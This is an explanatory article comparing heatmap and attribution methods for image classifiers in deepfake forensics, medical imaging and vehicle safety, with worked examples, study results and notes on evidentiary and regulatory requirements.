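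The scoring may favour LIME because the test altered the same SLIC superpixels that LIME was given, so each LIME coefficient referred to exactly one of them. The other methods calculated their maps in different units, and averaging those maps over superpixels could blur a peak on a boundary. Running Kernel SHAP on the same superpixels, or scoring all five methods on several segmentations, would show how much this affects the scores.

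The researchers averaged the Grad-CAM++ maps over all the convolutional layers, so the method's scores are poor evidence about the usual last-layer map. They also didn't include a control with randomly chosen regions, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.978 to 0.571 any three patches of the face would have produced.

Another difficulty is that the test's small, targeted changes reveal where the detector is easy to fool, which can differ from where it found the evidence for "fake". For example, a faint change might disrupt a weaker cue on the cheek but leave a strongly saturated cue around the mouth intact.

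The ranking of explanation methods can change with the test. Gowrisankar and Thing proposed explaining the genuine version of each face and then altering the same regions in the fake. Tsigos and colleagues applied both this test and their own to 150 images of each kind. On DeepFakes, LIME was the best of the five methods in their own test, with an accuracy of 0.101 (lower is better). In Gowrisankar and Thing's test, LIME was the worst, at 0.367, and SOBOL was the best, at 0.222. The tests measure different things, since the regions that make a genuine face look genuine need not be the ones that give a fake away. Tsigos and colleagues prefer their own test because people usually want an explanation when a detector reports a fake, but someone defending a genuine photograph might prefer Gowrisankar and Thing's.

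LIME is a reasonable first choice for a similar convolutional detector, but the result may not hold for newer detectors. Hopf and Timofte (2026), who organised a deepfake detection challenge, report that the top entries relied on large foundation models, ensembles and training on degraded images. LIME can treat an ensemble as one black box, whereas Grad-CAM would need a separate map for each network, and some networks may be transformers on which it works badly.

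### Why ordinary masking misleads a detector of artefacts

When part of an image is hidden, a deepfake detector can misclassify the fill as manipulation. According to Tsigos and colleagues, Gowrisankar and Thing found that replacing pixels with zeros or random values, or blurring them, could even raise the accuracy of deepfake detection.

When occlusion hides part of an image, the score drops by the evidence removed minus the evidence the fill adds. Suppose a face scores 0.90, which is 2.2 in log-odds. Hiding the mouth removes evidence worth 1.8, but the grey patch adds 1.5. The log-odds fall by only 0.3, which lowers the score to 0.87 and makes the mouth look almost irrelevant. LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE have the same error because they also use masked images.

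In the 2025 follow-up, Tsigos and colleagues instead fill each masked region with the matching piece of an altered copy of the fake face. The alterations are too faint to see, but the detector classifies the copy as genuine. The masked image therefore still looks like an ordinary face. They tested the new fill on the same detector and images as before. The table shows accuracy after changes to the top three regions, with the original fill first and the new fill second.

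| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.245 → 0.205 | 0.484 → 0.392 | 0.559 → 0.378 | 0.197 → 0.056 |
| SHAP | 0.450 → 0.249 | 0.637 → 0.482 | 0.543 → 0.430 | 0.344 → 0.129 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 → 0.383 | 0.512 → 0.555 | 0.574 → 0.506 | 0.313 → 0.152 |
| RISE | 0.686 → 0.618 | 0.622 → 0.784 | 0.734 → 0.830 | 0.513 → 0.322 |

LIME and SHAP improved on every kind of fake. SOBOL got worse on Face2Face, and RISE got worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap. On DeepFakes, SHAP's gap behind LIME shrank from 0.205 to 0.044, which suggests that the blurred fill caused most of the 2024 gap and the way SHAP distributes credit caused little of it.

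These gains call for some caution because the same kind of procedure produces the fill and runs the test, so a method using this fill may be learning where that procedure works best. Tsigos and colleagues argue that the two don't overlap, because the fill changes the entire image and the test changes only a few regions. But both search for small changes that fool the same detector, so an independent test would be more convincing. The new fill also takes thousands of extra queries per image, and the search for a copy that passes as genuine can fail.

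The fill also changes the meaning of a high value, which now indicates that invisible changes in a region helped reverse the decision. This is closer to what a gradient measures than to the effect of removing the mouth, and an examiner who uses the fill should describe the values that way.

### Evidence without a location

Image generators can leave traces that are not confined to any one region. FAU's *Hunting down deep fakes* (2025) describes traces in the frequencies of generated images, which researchers can see in a two-dimensional spectrogram. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, likewise describes a generator's fingerprints as spread throughout the image. The company uses Grad-CAM and later variants that do not average the gradients.

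If a generator leaves a faint grid that repeats every eight pixels, and a detector adds up the grid's strength over the picture, each of 50 equal regions supplies 2% of the evidence. SHAP correctly gives the regions equal credit, so its heatmap is a flat colour. If a tenth of the picture is enough for the detector's full score, hiding any one region doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives zero everywhere. Rescaling either map from 0 to 1 would turn tiny numerical differences into bright patches.

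Even a map with a clear peak doesn't identify which property of that region the detector uses. One detector might respond to the colour of the lips and another to missing sensor noise around them, and both would produce a map with a bright mouth. Finding out which cue a detector uses requires changing the suspected cue itself, such as altering the colour while keeping the noise. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) studies which cues are used by detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

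To measure the influence of different frequencies, the analyst can split the image into eight frequency bands and compute Shapley values for the bands instead of for regions. Eight bands allow 256 combinations, so the values can be computed exactly. A high value for one band, together with a flat region map, would point to a pattern spread across the picture. Removing a band also changes sharpness and can leave ripples near edges, so the analyst should apply the same filters to genuine photographs and check how their scores change.

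Some forensic maps don't use a classifier. Fraunhofer SIT (2024) shows a face coloured by its compression properties, with blue for authentic areas and red for deepfake ones. The colours represent a property of the file that another laboratory can measure again, but they don't explain a neural network's score.

Training data can contain cues unrelated to manipulation. *Fake or JPEG?* (2025) warns that many datasets for detecting generated images introduce unintended biases. If all the genuine training photographs were JPEG files and the fakes were not, a detector could learn to recognise compression. Its heatmap might then highlight a face only because the face has enough texture to show compression marks. Saving genuine and generated test images in the same format and comparing the detector's scores would reveal this bias more reliably than a heatmap.

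### Maps that match what people notice

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, compared 16 explanation methods, more than the deepfake studies did, on three versions of a ResNet-50 and one vision transformer, all trained to recognise pictures made by text-to-image generators. Unlike those studies, they measured how closely each heatmap matched human judgement, which they collected by asking 100 people to mark one or two points that showed traces of AI in fake images, 52 images in total.

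Poletti and colleagues regard faithfulness as already established by the papers that introduced each method. That is hard to accept for Eigen-CAM, which they include, because its map need not depend on the class. Because the study tests plausibility, it neither confirms nor contradicts LIME's lead in the 2024 comparison.

Poletti and colleagues' comparison shows that people and detectors can rely on very different cues. When people marked a human subject, they concentrated on the face and hands. The detectors' heatmaps agreed best with people's marks on pictures without human subjects. They agreed less on images from DALL-E 2, an older generator whose mistakes are easy to see, apparently because the detectors were using something else. The study also grouped the marks by the reason people gave. Across all methods and detectors, the best average similarity was 0.22 for nonsense writing and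 0.38 for texture and detail.

Those similarities are harder to interpret than correlations because they are cosine similarities between maps with no negative values, which can be high by chance. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.75, while two unrelated maps that are blank except for scattered marks would score much lower. The same problem affects the finding that eight CAM methods had similarities near or above 0.8 with one another. Measuring the similarity between shuffled maps would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

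A map that marks a deformed hand is wrong if the detector responded to a noise pattern. An examiner might still prefer that map because a jury can see the deformity. The examiner can instead point out the deformity separately, without attributing the observation to the detector.

### RealOrRender

RealOrRender is a German project on detecting AI-generated images and explaining the result. The Fraunhofer institute IOSB carried it out with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which funded it. Fraunhofer IOSB's *RealOrRender* page lists the project's dates as September 2024 to May 2026.

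Its detector combines an ordinary deep-learning classifier with a second method, which passes the image through a generative model and measures how well the model can reconstruct it. Generated images tend to reconstruct well, so a large error suggests a real photograph. Fraunhofer IOSB's 2026 account, *Reliably Detecting and Clearly Explaining Deepfake Images*, reports an overall detection rate between 85% and 91%.

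*Detection of Images Generated by Multi-Modal Models* (Burkart, 2025), a report published by BSI, evaluates existing explanation methods alongside a new combination of established ones. The project uses both heatmaps and methods that attribute a prediction to whole image segments. The evaluation used numerical criteria and user studies of trust, helpfulness and persuasiveness. Some methods, including the new combination, did well, while others fell short on complex detectors.

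The user studies measure something different from the numerical tests. A map can persuade people to trust the detector when it is wrong, which does more harm than a map they ignore.

Reconstruction also complicates the explanation. A flat grey patch is easy for a generative model to reproduce, so greying out part of a real photograph could lower the reconstruction error and make the picture look more artificial. Each masked image needs its own reconstruction, so LIME's default 1,000 masks would take about 17 minutes if each reconstruction took a second. An analyst could instead explain the two parts separately, with an error map for the reconstruction and an attribution map for the classifier.

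Fraunhofer IOSB is putting the results into a demonstrator that will initially assist BSI. The user uploads an image and receives a detection result, a visual explanation and a short text summary. According to Computer Weekly's *RealOrRender* article, the developers gave no information about its availability or a public version. A demonstrator at a security agency is closer to practical use than a research script, but it isn't validated for criminal casework. The 2024 and 2025 deepfake comparisons are research code, and a commercial product such as Reality Defender's still needs testing on the kind of material in the case.

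### What a court needs beyond a map

The demonstrator's published example shows a picture with a deepfake probability of 100%. The system's detection rate is 85% to 91%, so it must be wrong on many images, and a score of 100% does not make it certain that a picture is a deepfake. A court needs to know how often the detector is right on photographs like the one in dispute.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs. It is then nine times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph. If half of the photographs sent to the laboratory are fake, 90% of those the detector flags are fake. If one in a hundred is fake, only about 8% of the flagged photographs are, although the heatmap for any given photograph is the same in both cases.

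The error rate also has to come from suitable test images. One of Poletti and colleagues' ResNet-50 detectors scored 99.8 on photographs from the collection that supplied its genuine training images, but 74.8 on pictures from the generator GLIDE. These are F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms. A photograph sent through a messaging app may differ just as much from the training images, because the app shrinks and recompresses it. The laboratory should therefore send its validation images through the same app.

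Another examiner must be able to repeat the result. They need the original file, since a screenshot can destroy the evidence, and a record of every step before the classifier. For instance, Tsigos and colleagues enlarge the detected face box by a factor of 1.3 to include some background, and a different crop could change both the score and the map. The opposing side also needs the software version and enough access to run its own tests. Silicon Saxony's *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, a summary of the white paper, lists disagreement between methods and manipulation of explanations among the open problems, and adds that standardised methods are still lacking.

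In an academic treatise on media forensics, Krätzer (2025) writes that standard operating procedures for the field would have to come from a responsible authority such as BSI, so research papers can't set those standards themselves.

In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 16, 2026. Under the usual rulemaking calendar, the rule cannot take effect before December 1, 2027.

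A heatmap could help show that a detector was applied unreliably, for example if the detector responded to a news channel's logo, but it cannot show that the method is reliable in general. Rule 707 wouldn't govern the authenticity of a disputed photograph, which falls under Rule 901.

The EU AI Act classes systems that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, except some that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties for this category to December 2, 2027.

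Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that are based on a high-risk system and significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, subject to exceptions in other law. None of these articles requires a heatmap, and a heatmap alone would not satisfy Article 86 because it doesn't show how the investigator or prosecutor used the score.

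### One examiner's report

In a hypothetical fraud case, an examiner receives a photograph of a face sent through a messaging app. The laboratory's detector gives it a score of 0.94 for "manipulated", above the threshold of 0.80. The examiner has validated the detector on 400 manipulated and 400 genuine faces sent through the same app. It flagged 352 of the manipulated faces (88%) and 24 of the genuine ones (6%).

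LIME marks the mouth as the most influential region in all ten runs. Hiding the mouth lowers the score to 0.58 with a mean-colour fill and 0.63 with inpainting. The examiner also hides the mouths of 20 genuine faces with the same two fills, which changes their scores by no more than 0.03. The first draft of the report contains six statements.

| Draft statement | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
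| "The detector scored the photograph 0.94, above its threshold." | Yes. Another examiner can repeat the query |
| "There is a 94% chance that the photograph is fake." | No. The score is not a measured frequency, and the chance also depends on the other evidence in the case |
| "The mouth contributed to the score." | Yes, for this detector. Both fills lowered the score, and neither had much effect on genuine faces |
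| "The detector found blending marks around the lips." | No. The map gives a location, and the detector could have responded to colour, texture or compression there |
| "Someone altered the mouth." | No. An unaltered mouth can also trigger a false alarm |
| "The eyes are genuine, because the map is dark there." | No. The detector may have missed an alteration, or the mouth may have supplied enough evidence without the eyes |

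The examiner can replace the second statement with the validation result. A score above 0.80 was about 15 times as common among manipulated test faces as among genuine ones. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 24 false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 4% to 9%, which puts the ratio between roughly 10 and 21.

An examiner who has the original file and the camera can test the fifth statement independently using sensor noise. Suppose the noise correlates with the camera's pattern at about 0.02 in the rest of the face, and the mouth covers 300 by 150 pixels. For unrelated noise over that many pixels, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so a correlation of 0.02 should be detectable at the mouth too. If it is missing only there, and the examiner has ruled out that the area is too dark, overexposed or heavily compressed to show the pattern,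 there are grounds to suspect a local alteration.

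## Explaining classifiers in medicine, transport and other safety-critical work

Manufacturers build image classifiers to detect disease on scans, drowsiness in drivers and children left behind in cars. Developers use explanation maps to find faults in these classifiers before anyone relies on them. An operator, such as a radiologist, may see a map beside the classifier's score while making a decision. A manufacturer seeking approval may also include maps in its evidence that the system is safe.

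### What each use requires

| Use | What the user needs | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Leads from many images | Grad-CAM for screening, a pixel method for small marks, clustering for large sets of errors | Treating a lead as proof |
| Supporting an operator | A stable map of one image within seconds | Grad-CAM, if it has done well on that kind of finding | A neat map makes a wrong score more convincing |
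| Evidence for approval | Error rates and repeatable tests of known hazards | Controlled image edits, with maps to show what prompted them | A few good examples take the place of tests |

A misleading map may waste an hour of a developer's time, so a fast, imperfect method is good enough for suggesting what to investigate. An operator usually can't test a map before acting on it, so the method has to be more reliable. LIME with few samples is a poor choice for operators because a second run on the same image may highlight different regions. For approval, a map of one image is little evidence of how the network will handle other images.

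Research papers and commercial products differ in how often they include maps. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* (Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues, 2026) compares its classifier with eight earlier ones, listing seven as having no explanation and one as not emphasising it. These eight papers were not chosen through a systematic review, so they may not be representative. By contrast, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already display the location of findings.

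### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

Saporta and colleagues tested whether seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, highlight the areas of X-rays that radiologists would mark. The test covered ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. The main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so classification errors did not count against the methods.

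Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but still did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than theirs, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). In the journal version of *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

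The results for support devices, such as tubes and wires, show how much Grad-CAM's coarse grid can limit overlap. The network detected these devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the overlap was only 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357. The grid had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels across. A tube 20 pixels wide running straight down a column of cells would fill only 14% of their area, so even a map that selected exactly the right cells would have an overlap of about 0.14.

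Maps also tended to overlap better when the network was more confident. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps could therefore be a safer decision aid when the network makes a confident positive prediction. However, the rank correlation was only 0.285 over 2,365 cases, too weak to establish that any single map is reliable. They conclude that these methods are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

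### When a correct map gets a low score

A faithful map can fail a localisation test if the classifier relies on something outside the marked area, as the husky classifier did with snow. Saporta and colleagues therefore caution that poor localisation in their own results could mean that the network relies on the wrong evidence and the map correctly shows it, that the network is sound but the map is wrong, or that both are faulty. They call the second case the "nightmare scenario", because developers might reject a good network. Developers can distinguish these cases by changing the image and scoring it again, but not by comparing maps with radiologists' outlines.

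### From a suspicious map to a controlled edit

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn. One dataset had 408 positive X-rays from publications and other online sources and 112,120 negative ones from a single US institution. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as in image processing or lettering style, therefore also predicted the diagnosis.

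The first warning was that the network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible causes, but performance also dropped when they used simpler networks and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then made pixel maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the film and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues describe this kind of method as guaranteed to credit important pixels and no others. The impossibility theorem discussed earlier shows that such a guarantee doesn't cover every sense of "important", so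 the markers' importance still had to be tested directly.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. If the network used the markers, the swap should raise the negative image's score and lower the positive image's score. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images.

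| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the positive image's marker on the negative image | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Put the negative image's marker on the positive image | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Move a negative image's shoulders to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

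The last column follows from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(n + 1) when r of n random edits have a stronger effect. Dividing the odds by 280, as in the second row, would lower a probability of 90% to about 3%.

The swaps confirm that the markers strongly affected the scores of these two images. If they had changed the scores no more than swapping a typical random patch, that would have been evidence against the network using the shortcut, however bright the marker was on the map. But a single pair doesn't show how many of the network's decisions depend on markers. A developer could repeat the swap on several hundred pairs and count how often the decision changes.

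The control could also be stricter, because most random patches of an X-ray contain no lettering and the network might be reacting to any unfamiliar letters. Swapping markers between two positive X-rays would introduce similar lettering and edges without changing the source. If those swaps had little effect, the network would more likely be reacting to the marker's association with the positive dataset.

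DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed markers and the borders of the film. Such edits can reveal differences between the classes that a heatmap misses, although a classifier may not use all of them. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, which suggests that the edits covered most of the features they used.

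Covering the markers and retraining would fix only part of the problem, because the network could still use the patient's position. The same difference in positioning appeared in the Spanish data, so that shortcut could also explain some of the performance that remained there. A test at a new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that both hospitals share.

### Shortcuts without a location

An overall difference in sharpness or contrast can predict a label without producing a bright patch on a saliency map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for such shortcuts in the data instead. A "detective" is a network trained to recognise one property, such as sharpness. If it can separate positive from negative images in a medical dataset, a diagnostic network could use the same property.

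The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues had combined positive X-rays from a BIMCV collection with negative ones from another collection, and their networks still learned shortcuts. Combining sources can create differences that neither source has alone. Detectives find only the properties they were trained to recognise, and they can't show whether a particular diagnostic network uses those properties.

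*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) applies such checks before training. Its software, AutoQC, summarises a large collection of X-rays and suggests images for people to review. This takes less work than discovering a shortcut in a finished network, but the finished network still needs testing because the review may miss problems.

### LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on mammograms and brain scans

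Two studies ran LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on the same medical classifier, and both preferred Grad-CAM. But neither provides strong evidence that Grad-CAM's maps were the most faithful.

*Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* judged the explanation maps by eye, mainly on one benign and one malignant example. Grad-CAM followed the shapes of the lesions most closely, LIME covered them only partly, and Kernel SHAP picked out some of their edges. Five runs of LIME on one image differed substantially, while the Kernel SHAP runs differed less.

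The set-up favoured methods that highlight a bright patch in the middle. The researchers had cropped each abnormal mammogram around its lesion, so even a central blob would have overlapped it. The network was also small. Its last convolutional layer had a 53 by 53 grid, far finer than the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50, and each cell responded to an area of only 24 by 24 pixels. A map built from such cells can trace a bright lesion even if the classifier doesn't use the lesion's outline. The randomisation test described earlier would have helped check for this.

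The classifier did poorly on malignant cases, which matter most. It detected only 48% of them on average, and the test set contained just eight. Its overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 65% for always answering "normal". A radiologist who saw a well-shaped Grad-CAM map could easily overestimate the classifier.

Alelyani and colleagues used a much more accurate classifier, a ResNet-50 that sorted brain MRI scans into three tumour types or "no tumour" after another network had reduced the noise in each scan. The ResNet-50 classified 98.93% of 1,311 test images correctly. They compared 24 maps from each method by how strongly each map concentrated on the tumour (the focus ratio) and how much the classifier's score dropped after the highlighted areas were deleted.

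| Method | Focus ratio | Score drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.678 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.526 | 0.554 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.581 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Alelyani and colleagues favour Grad-CAM because its maps are compact and concentrate on the tumour. This is reasonable for a display, but the focus ratio measures localisation. If the network had relied on a scanner label, a map that correctly highlighted the label would have had a low focus ratio.

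The deletion result slightly favours LIME, but the evidence is weak. If the score drops for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3, each average over 24 maps would have a standard error of about 0.06, twice the gap between LIME and Grad-CAM. The fill used for deletion could also change the ranking of the methods.

Alelyani and colleagues also infer from the Grad-CAM maps that the network doesn't rely on spurious patterns. The maps can't establish this, because some shortcuts aren't tied to a particular part of the image. The network made no errors on the "no tumour" class, which is a reason to check where those scans came from. If they came from different scanners than the tumour scans, the network could have learned to tell the scanners apart, as the COVID-19 networks did with their sources. Testing the network on tumour-free and tumour scans from the same scanner would check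 for this better than more heatmaps would.

Other studies compared maps by eye and preferred different methods. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) judged Score-CAM and Fast XRAI, which assigns values to regions, the best of several methods on a brain tumour classifier. But for one type of tumour, the Score-CAM map marked three regions, while the scan had two.

Visual checks are also common in newer work on wounds. *DFU_DIALNet* (Mahmud, Reza and colleagues, 2025) uses Grad-CAM and LIME to check that a detector of diabetic foot ulcers looks at the ulcer. It shrinks each photograph to 96 by 96 pixels, so the last convolutional layer of its EfficientNetB0 has a grid of only 3 by 3 cells. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would be too coarse to separate the ulcer's edge from the surrounding skin or a dressing.

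### Grouping a car camera's errors by cause

A car's monitoring system can make thousands of errors in testing, too many for engineers to inspect one heatmap at a time. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which sorts the errors into groups that probably share a cause. The researchers developed it with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. One of IEE's systems crops a driver's eyes from a camera image and classifies the gaze into eight directions.

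HUDD starts with the test images that the network got wrong. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each one and saves the relevance of every neuron in every layer. The resulting heatmaps can be large. One convolutional layer of AlexNet, for example, gives a heatmap of 169 by 256 values. HUDD rescales the values and measures how far apart two images are at a given layer with the Euclidean distance,

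d(a, b) = √Σ (Hₐ − H_b)²,

where Hₐ and H_b are the two heatmaps and the sum runs over all their values.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and images A, B and C have relevances of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The distance between A and B is 0.14, while C is 1.13 from A and 0.99 from B. HUDD would group A with B first because the network used similar internal evidence for both errors.

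The clustering starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. HUDD does this for each layer, chooses the number of groups beyond which adding more brings little improvement, and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. An engineer looks at a few images from each group to find what they have in common, such as a closed eye or a head turned to one side.

Fahmy and colleagues used HUDD to sort each network's errors, which numbered between 506 and 5,371, into 11 to 20 groups. In a later user study, five random images per group were enough for an analyst to identify the cause of the errors. An engineer would therefore look at no more than 100 images instead of hundreds or thousands.

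HUDD also helps choose new training images by selecting the unlabelled images closest to the error groups. Engineers then label these images and use them to retrain the network. In tests on six networks, HUDD found all the distinct causes of error, and retraining improved accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points, though other networks may improve much less. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand later presented the method as a tool in *HUDD* (2022).

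Relevance propagation is a sensible choice because the clustering needs a value for every neuron. But Fahmy and colleagues reject Grad-CAM partly on the grounds that it does not work with convolutional layers, which is mistaken, since Grad-CAM was designed for those layers. Their propagation rule for linear layers uses only positive weights, so those heatmaps omit evidence against the chosen class. Two errors with different opposing evidence could therefore end up in the same group.

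Later work by the same team suggests that errors can be grouped without heatmaps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) introduced SAFE, which groups images by visual similarity, using features from a separate network trained on ordinary photographs. SAFE doesn't need access to the internals of the network under test.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods, some of which used HUDD's heatmaps. The six test cases included drowsiness detection, steering and finding unattended children. The researchers created errors with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so they could check the clusters against those causes.

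The best combination used features from a pretrained network, not heatmaps. On average, 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. It also worked when a cause accounted for fewer than 10% of the errors. However, poor lighting and camera faults are easy to see in an image, which favours grouping by appearance. Heatmaps might still help when two images look alike but the network fails on them for different reasons.

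A group of similar errors can suggest a cause but doesn't confirm it. An engineer who suspects that a turned head causes gaze errors can use a simulator to produce the same face at several head angles with everything else fixed. A sharp rise in errors as the angle increases would confirm the cause more directly than a heatmap.

### What safety standards ask for

Fahmy and colleagues explain how this kind of analysis fits the car industry's safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. Engineers have to identify the conditions that could make a component unsafe, plan countermeasures and show that those conditions are unlikely to occur. They can set a target for accuracy, but this is not enough under ISO/PAS 21448, because a dangerous situation may be missing from the test set.

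Grouping a classifier's errors can reveal conditions in which it fails despite high overall accuracy. For example, the simulator that generated the eye images for IEE's gaze detector sampled head angles evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, so only 5% of the images would fall within 1.5 degrees of either extreme, where one eye is barely visible. A network that failed on all of those images and no others would have 95% accuracy but would be unreliable whenever the driver turned fully to the side.

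How serious a fault is depends on its consequences as well as its cause. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a bag in a child seat, which might often trigger a false alarm without endangering anyone. If a classifier gets the driver's gaze direction wrong, it could fail to detect that the driver isn't watching the road. If retraining doesn't solve a problem, the manufacturer may need another safeguard, such as adding radar to the camera.

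The full standard ISO 21448 replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, and in December 2024 ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance on AI in road vehicles. In aviation, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for developers and investigators from explanations for the system's operators. Operators need information that is relevant, detailed enough and available in time to act on. An explanation map that takes 50 seconds to produce would be too slow for a pilot, though it could still help an investigator.

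Medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on transparency in June 2024. They ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Neither these principles nor EASA's paper prescribes heatmaps. A manufacturer that includes heatmaps should also report how often they fail on the intended kind of image, and the results of any tests that edited images to check what the heatmaps seemed to show.

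### Networks built to be interpretable

Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in 2019, arguing that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She therefore recommends models whose reasoning people can inspect directly. One such model, ProtoPNet, classifies an image by comparing its parts with typical parts of each class.

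*MedicalPatchNet* classifies chest X-rays by dividing each image into patches, scoring each patch separately and combining the scores. The map of patch scores is part of the calculation, so it needs no post-hoc estimate. Unlike a cell in a ResNet's class activation map, a patch score depends only on the pixels inside the patch.

The usual argument against interpretable networks is that they are less accurate. Attaoui and colleagues describe a tension between performance and explainability, and *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* uses the same argument to justify post-hoc methods. In *MedicalPatchNet*, however, the interpretable network performed only slightly worse than EfficientNetV2-S, a standard network.

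| Average result | MedicalPatchNet | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ten findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUROC, all 14 classes | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity, all 14 classes | 0.763 | 0.798 |
| Specificity, all 14 classes | 0.851 | 0.844 |

The AUROC is almost the same on the ten findings, so a large loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Over all 14 classes, the patch network misses about 237 of every 1,000 positive cases, compared with 202 for the standard network, but raises seven fewer false alarms per 1,000 negative cases. A different threshold could catch some of the missed cases but would raise more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and on what happens after a missed diagnosis.

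Scoring patches separately also limits what the network can learn. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with the chest's, and no small patch contains both. The map also doesn't show what in a patch produced its score, because each score still comes from a deep network.

An interpretable model can also learn shortcuts. If a patch network relied on a laterality marker, the patch containing it would get a high score, and a developer could see exactly how much it contributed. But a difference in sharpness could raise every patch's score a little, which would be as hard to notice as on a post-hoc map. Developers would still need to check the data and edit the images.

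For a new system, it makes sense to train an interpretable network alongside a standard one and use the interpretable one if its accuracy is close enough. This doesn't help a hospital that has to explain a decision made by a network already in use, because explanations from an interpretable network trained afterwards would apply only to that network's own scores.
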